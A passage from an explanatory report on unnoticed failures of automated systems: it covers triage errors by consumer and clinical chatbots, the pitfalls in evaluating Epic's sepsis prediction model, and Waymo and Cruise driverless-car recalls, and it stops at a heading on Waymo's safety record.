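Consumer chatbots have similar problems, and no clinician reads their answers first. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

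When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in a borderline case, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable. More worryingly, in the case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger he was in.

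The study is best known for finding that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). The 64 responses came from four cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one, the chatbot correctly described raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A patient who reads that the chatbot has considered the warning sign has less reason to question its conclusion. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

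*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cases on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses when they had to choose a letter, as in the original test, and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text. But in all of those free-text errors, the models told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scale ranks below going to the emergency department now. Many free-text answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient should check, and a test with only one message gives the patient no chance to report the result.

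Format can also have the opposite effect. On an asthma case that the team wrote itself, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but chose the right letter in only 4 of 25 multiple-choice answers. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health.

Newer models still sometimes make these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares models using 150 answers from each to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 answers about high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively.

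### Do assistants reduce clinicians' own errors?

Clinicians also make errors of omission, and an assistant can supply what they forget. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 US doctors NOHARM cases to answer with or without AI tools. The doctors wrote higher-scoring plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, although they left out many of the model's useful suggestions.

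The largest test with real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the recent benchmarks. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for advice or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. With the tool, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

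In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The larger reductions came after Penda coached its clinicians and tracked how often they left red alerts unresolved.

Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final check of the diagnosis gave a green tick, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its check of the treatment did. Both rates were about twice as high after red alerts, but the error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whatever the colour. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of the errors the tool seemed to miss may be differences of opinion.

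*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a follow-up randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, again using GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was also compatible with no effect. Reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. An expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate and 4.2% to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The panel reviewed only advice the tool gave, so it could not identify problems the tool had missed. No serious harm was traceable to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

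Individual patients can benefit even when an average barely changes. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a child who may need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," she says. Early results from another live study are also encouraging. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians stopped none of the conversations under the preset safety rules, and stepped in with corrections or additions in at most six. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot.

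### What can a reviewer learn from the notes?

The favourable ratings in Kenya came from reviewers who read notes and never met the patients. If a clinician doesn't ask about a symptom, neither the assistant nor a later reviewer will find it in the record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested whether this matters at two clinics in Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without being told which was which.

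For 59 patients, academic physicians also judged the plans from the written records. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance. In the wider sample of about 450 patients, the feedback reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 points, from 38%. It did not change the share with a missing diagnosis, which was 43%.

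Laboratory tests provided an objective check. About 11% of the adults in the anaemia analysis had the condition. After the feedback, health workers chose to test 14.5% of these adults for anaemia, up from 9.1%. But the share who had anaemia and would have gone untested hardly changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%, because almost all the extra tests were for people who did not have it. The physicians missed as many cases as the health workers did.

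The health workers noticed few problems. They said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error by the model in 0.5%, although reporting one meant filling in an explanation. Incomplete notes explain only part of the result, because giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its advice only slightly. The academic physicians may also have been right to prefer the revised plans. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have judged the long-term benefits of treatment better.

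## Why did a widely used sepsis alert look better on paper than on the ward?

The Epic Sepsis Model may be the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. The model reads each patient's record about every 15 minutes and produces a score for sepsis risk from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. The aim is to start treatment sooner, since studies link each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths.

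### What did version 1 learn to predict?

Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

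Researchers at the University of Michigan got a much lower figure, an AUROC of 0.63. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors gave antibiotics on time in all but 183 of the 843 sepsis cases that the model caught.

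Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from how Epic had labeled sepsis. It had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that the model therefore predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, but he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

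Version 1 added to the problem by using antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2 p.m., suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and at 2:15 the score crosses the alert threshold. At 4 p.m. a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, which completes the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against those criteria, the alert came almost two hours early, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before it fired.

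If another patient has the same illness but no doctor suspects it, the record contains no antibiotic order, so the score stays lower and no alert appears. A model that depends on such orders is therefore most likely to miss the patients with the greatest need for an alert.

### How good were the scores before doctors acted?

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores given after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis).

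| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The impressive result in the first row has no clinical value because it includes scores from after sepsis was obvious. The second row shows the usual test, but doctors had often acted already: in 85% of sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, the model did no better than guessing.

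Some of this fall would be expected of any model, because the record contains less information early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended more on what clinicians had done.

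The AUROC was still just 0.55 when Kamran and colleagues ignored the tests and used only antibiotic and fluid orders as the cut-off. This result addresses the concern that the earliest cut-off may be too strict, since a doctor who orders a blood culture might have only a mild suspicion, and an alert could still prompt a decision to start treatment.

The timing was no better in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits there from 2023. The alert never appeared for 3,180 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis. For the rest, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

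### Could a poor predictor still help patients?

In response to the Michigan findings, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model in different workflows had reported benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

One of those results comes from a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, which Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after an average of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours under standard care, and overall antibiotic use did not rise. The hospital also notified an emergency department pharmacist, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could still save time if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare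 the drug.

Dutta and colleagues also discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower once staff received alerts. They consider it weak evidence because the study used billing codes to find sepsis patients. Greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the measured death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

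A vendor's sepsis model for children had similarly mixed results in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025). Its accuracy was below the vendor's figures, yet after two emergency departments introduced it, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths also fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

### Did version 2 fix the problem?

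Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis, and let hospitals tune the model on their own patients' records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far, covering 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model first. Version 2 produced the live alerts while version 1 ran unseen on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, the team found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

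| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new alerts may have affected which patients got cultures and antibiotics, and therefore who counted as having sepsis, but sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

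The newer model also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

Dutta and colleagues, who ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores, likewise concluded that accuracy held up before treatment. But with the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than guessing, but the drop means that some of the accuracy depended on information that arrived after a doctor had ordered the test.

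The thresholds in the table matter as much as the AUROCs. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would have noticed only that there were fewer alerts.

The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon. Their data came only from large referral hospitals, where cases are more complex and sepsis tends to start later in the stay. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 had also done worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

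The last row of the table makes the 60% figure less reassuring. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because they vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If those patients count as cases without a usable warning, the share of all Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught falls to:

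60% × (100% − 30.1%) = 42%

At Emory the same calculation gives 54%. These patients had just arrived, so staff were probably examining them anyway, and a prediction would have had little time to help. But a hospital that expects the alert to cover every arriving patient would be wrong about a large group of them.

### Who gets no alert?

An example with 1,000 encounters, 35 of them involving sepsis, illustrates Emory's results. A model with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity would catch 21 of the 35 cases and miss 14. It would also give false alerts for 6% of the 965 patients without sepsis, or about 58 people. Staff would therefore see about 79 alerts, roughly one in four of them correct.

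Staff can examine the 58 patients with false alerts and dismiss the alerts. The 14 missed cases are the silent failures, because the system does not distinguish them from the other 907 patients without an alert, who do not have sepsis. Some of the 14 will look ill enough for a doctor to notice without an alert.

A hospital can lower the alert threshold to miss fewer patients, but this causes more false alarms. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. EHRIntelligence describes a study of version 1 in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and made late detection worse.

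Even the figure of 14 omits some patients. The Sepsis-3 label that Wong and colleagues used requires a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it includes only patients whom doctors eventually treated. If neither the model nor the staff recognised a patient's sepsis, the study would count that patient among the 907 correct results. If the model raised an alert and doctors wrongly dismissed it, the study would count the alert as false.

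### One score per stay, or every score?

A patient who stays for three days receives almost 300 scores. Researchers usually keep only the highest and check whether the model ever flagged the patient before sepsis began. Nurses and doctors instead need to know whether the alert now on the screen means that this patient is about to develop sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares per-stay and per-prediction results from the same data. An untuned version 2 of the model ran silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 when judged per stay but 0.62 when judged per prediction. At an alert threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for every true one per stay, and 24 per prediction.

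The same scores can give very different results depending on whether they are evaluated per stay or per prediction. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday morning, drops, and crosses it again on Wednesday, six hours before sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues' per-stay method uses only the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so the stay counts as a success and Monday's alert has no effect. Under the per-prediction method, Monday's alert is a false alarm because no sepsis followed within eight hours.

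The per-stay method also compares unequal periods. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score over the whole stay, but half of them went home within 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert. The median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

Other teams found a smaller gap. Per-prediction AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 in Wong and colleagues' study, for sepsis within four hours, and 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' study, for sepsis within eight. Both teams tested tuned models, which may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues' method may also contribute. They calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not improve the model's measured accuracy. But even with tuning, false alerts were a heavy burden. Staff at the four health systems would have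 had to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later, correct one just before sepsis begins, so staff would see no alert even as the patient's score rose.

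Which way of counting is more useful depends on how the hospital uses the score. The per-stay figures are a reasonable guide if the score is used to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay. If the alert interrupts a nurse to prompt immediate action, the per-prediction figures are closer to what the nurse will experience.

Tuttle and colleagues' results also show how one threshold can fail a group of patients. The per-stay AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, but a score of 25 or more caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest group, compared with 67% in the oldest. The model ranked the youngest patients by risk more accurately than the oldest, but gave most of the young patients with sepsis scores too low to trigger an alert. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so the 35% is imprecise.

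### Which patients count as having sepsis?

No single test confirms sepsis, so every evaluation depends on a definition. Dutta and colleagues evaluated one set of scores, from 198,494 encounters, against three common definitions. Sepsis-3 requires signs of a suspected infection, such as a culture and antibiotics, together with failing organs. SEP-1, which the US government uses to report on hospital quality, requires signs of inflammation and failing organs. The Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track sepsis, requires a longer course of antibiotics. The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

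| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, and only the definition of sepsis changes. A vendor that wanted the highest AUROC would choose SEP-1, and one that wanted the most trustworthy alerts would choose Sepsis-3. Comparing version 2's results with the AUROC of 0.63 from Michigan in 2021 is also risky, because that study used a different definition. Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two versions is safer, since it used the same patients and the same label for both.

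The definition of sepsis also sets the time from which researchers measure the warning. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. By that standard, Emory's median warning of 1.9 hours would come about five hours late. But people who read a case description in a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. In the Emory cases that version 2 caught, its alert still came a median of 1.4 hours before the treating clinicians placed their first order.

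### Epic's reply

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. As TechTarget reports in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the range hospitals expected from Epic's own figures. The tools that predict unplanned readmission and the need for end-of-life care also fell short of Epic's ranges. The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had the highest pooled AUROC, at 0.79.

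Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. It said the current sepsis model has built-in local tuning to deal with differences between sites, and cited the study at four health systems as independent validation. It also said the central finding, that such models benefit from local validation and customisation, is consistent with the guidance it already gives customers.

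The reply is fair about version 2, which performed clearly better than the pooled figure. But all four health systems in the study Epic cites had tuned the model, and positive predictive value still ranged from 13% to 26% across them. A hospital can't know from tuning alone how well the model will perform, so each one has to check it on its own patients.

The reply also does not apply to hospitals that have not changed versions. According to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues report, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

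## What have driverless cars got wrong without noticing?

Hospitals learned about the Epic model's weaknesses mostly from outside researchers, whereas US law requires makers of driverless cars to report some weaknesses themselves. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The report describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually new software, which may not require a visit to a garage.

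These reports are the most detailed public explanations of how driverless cars go wrong, but the company writes them, and they cover only defects it has acknowledged. The form has a space for any warning that can accompany the fault, and Waymo left it empty in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

### Why did Waymo's cars drive past school buses?

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and swings out the stop sign on its side, other drivers must stop because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then moved off while the lights were still flashing.

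In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the fault involves software features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo knew of no such problem with these features before a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed the waiting Waymo car as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped, and the car drove on.

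The fault could occur even when the car detected the bus. According to Waymo, the sensors and the software for avoiding people and collisions worked normally throughout. Nothing would therefore have caused an onboard collision check to reject the path, as long as no child was in it.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. This was the first event that Waymo later tied to the fault. The company's monitoring detected it, and nobody issued a citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, an internal committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and a hotfix reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December.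 It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

People outside the company had noticed too. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The car came out of a side street, stopped, then went around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's first investigation on 17 October, dates this event to 22 September as well. The descriptions differ, so it may not be the event that Waymo's monitoring found.

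The notice lists one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA still thought other incidents were highly likely to have occurred, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### Did the school bus fix work?

School Transportation News reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. By early December 2025, the district had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

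Some of these passings came late enough to raise doubts about the hotfix. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the district counted five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the cars in November may not yet have had the new software, but every affected car had it by 1 December.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused and said it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

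Eleven months later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said it opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

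NHTSA's figure doesn't show that the fix did nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the period since the fix is almost a year. Suppose NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 of them before the fix and 60 after it. At two million miles a week, and leaving out school holidays, the cars might have driven 18 million miles in the first period and 90 million in the second:

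before: 40 ÷ 18 = 2.2 incidents per million miles

after: 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67 incidents per million miles

The rate would have fallen by 70% even though most of the incidents came after the fix. Regulators could still reasonably call that inadequate, because the recall was meant to keep the cars stationary. Without the real totals, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation.

Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and reports it, and schools close for much of the summer. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but that would also be true if it had never looked for any. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and some of the security videos show them doing so alongside the Waymo cars.

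The incidents after the hotfix may have causes that it did not address. For example, in the Austin incident of 12 January 2026 that NTSB investigated, a remote worker had given the car a wrong answer. NHTSA has asked what caused the later incidents but has not yet published a conclusion.

### How did the cars end up in closed freeway lanes?

Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years and began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

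NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Suppose a truck ahead brakes hard while the lane behind a row of cones is empty. If the software treats the truck as the greater danger, the closed lane is the best escape route. As with the school buses, a sensible rule can produce a dangerous action when the software ranks it above another.

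Waymo began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. These measures did not prevent the Bay Area events a month later, and Waymo then restricted freeway driving again. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 events.

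Waymo rolled out the remedy to its fleet between 16 and 29 June. It improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the second freeway recall, 26E086, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo had updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). If these dates are right, the update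 failed within three days. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) instead dates an incursion by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the update.

According to Rivers, a fourth car tried to overtake highway patrol officers the next day as they were creating a rolling roadblock to slow traffic. The car briefly used the shoulder, and another driver's video of the scene spread on social media.

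California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard and had continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action before the ban can end. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also paused freeway service in its other markets.

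Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, including sixth-generation cars that the June recall left out. For now, the remedy is to keep all the recalled vehicles off freeways. The autumn failures may differ technically from those in May, and the public accounts do not explain why the June software failed to prevent them. Even so, the cars did not reliably stay out of closed lanes after Waymo had twice restricted freeway driving, focused on this exact hazard and updated every car.

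### What if the car detects the hazard and still responds wrongly?

Better detection would not have prevented every failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher flood risk, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

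Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the second freeway one, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed.

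On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath.

After a collision, the software could either keep the car still or pull it over. Pulling over clears the road after a minor bump, but it is dangerous if someone may be under the car. According to Cruise's recall report, the software classed the impact as a side collision and therefore pulled the car over. The car dragged the woman trapped underneath about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

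Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's side cameras had a view of the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. It also recorded the wrong type of collision and carried out the standard manoeuvre for that type.

The failure then stayed hidden from one regulator for days. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The California DMV said the video Cruise showed it that day ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had not pointed out the dragging and had relied on the video to show it, despite problems with the internet connection. The DMV received the longer footage on 13 October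 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Who noticed first?

The table lists the earliest known event of each kind and who is known to have noticed it. The times in the last column are based on the first major response on the public record, so they don't all measure the same thing.

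| Failure | First known event | Who noticed | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring; local television | 44 days to start of hotfix |
| Passing school buses after the fix | By 1 December 2025 | Austin school district | About 11 months to recall query |
| Ramp closures, Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | Not public | 9 days to Waymo's review |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Not public | Same day, driving restrictions |
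| Lane closures, Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | Police and passengers, in at least one case | 1 day to freeway restrictions |
| Closed lanes, autumn | 1 October 2026 | Not public | 36 days to software update |
| Overtaking a police roadblock | About 10 November 2026 | Police; another driver | About 1 day to California's ban |
| Cruise dragging | 2 October 2023 | People at the scene; Cruise staff | 22 days to permit suspension |

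Responses tended to be fast when police were present or the event was dramatic. Wilkins describes a couple whose Waymo sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it. The couple almost certainly noticed the error, but the software was still treating the closed lane as drivable.

Passing a school bus attracts less attention. The car moves slowly and smoothly, and a passenger looking at a phone may notice nothing. The bus driver may see it, but a complaint without a number plate or video is easy to lose. Austin had bought its cameras to catch human drivers. Without them, there would probably be far less evidence that the violations continued after the hotfix.

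Waymo deserves credit for its monitoring, which found a school bus event that had not led to a citation. Engineers used the rise in such events to find the cause.

### How good is Waymo's overall safety record?

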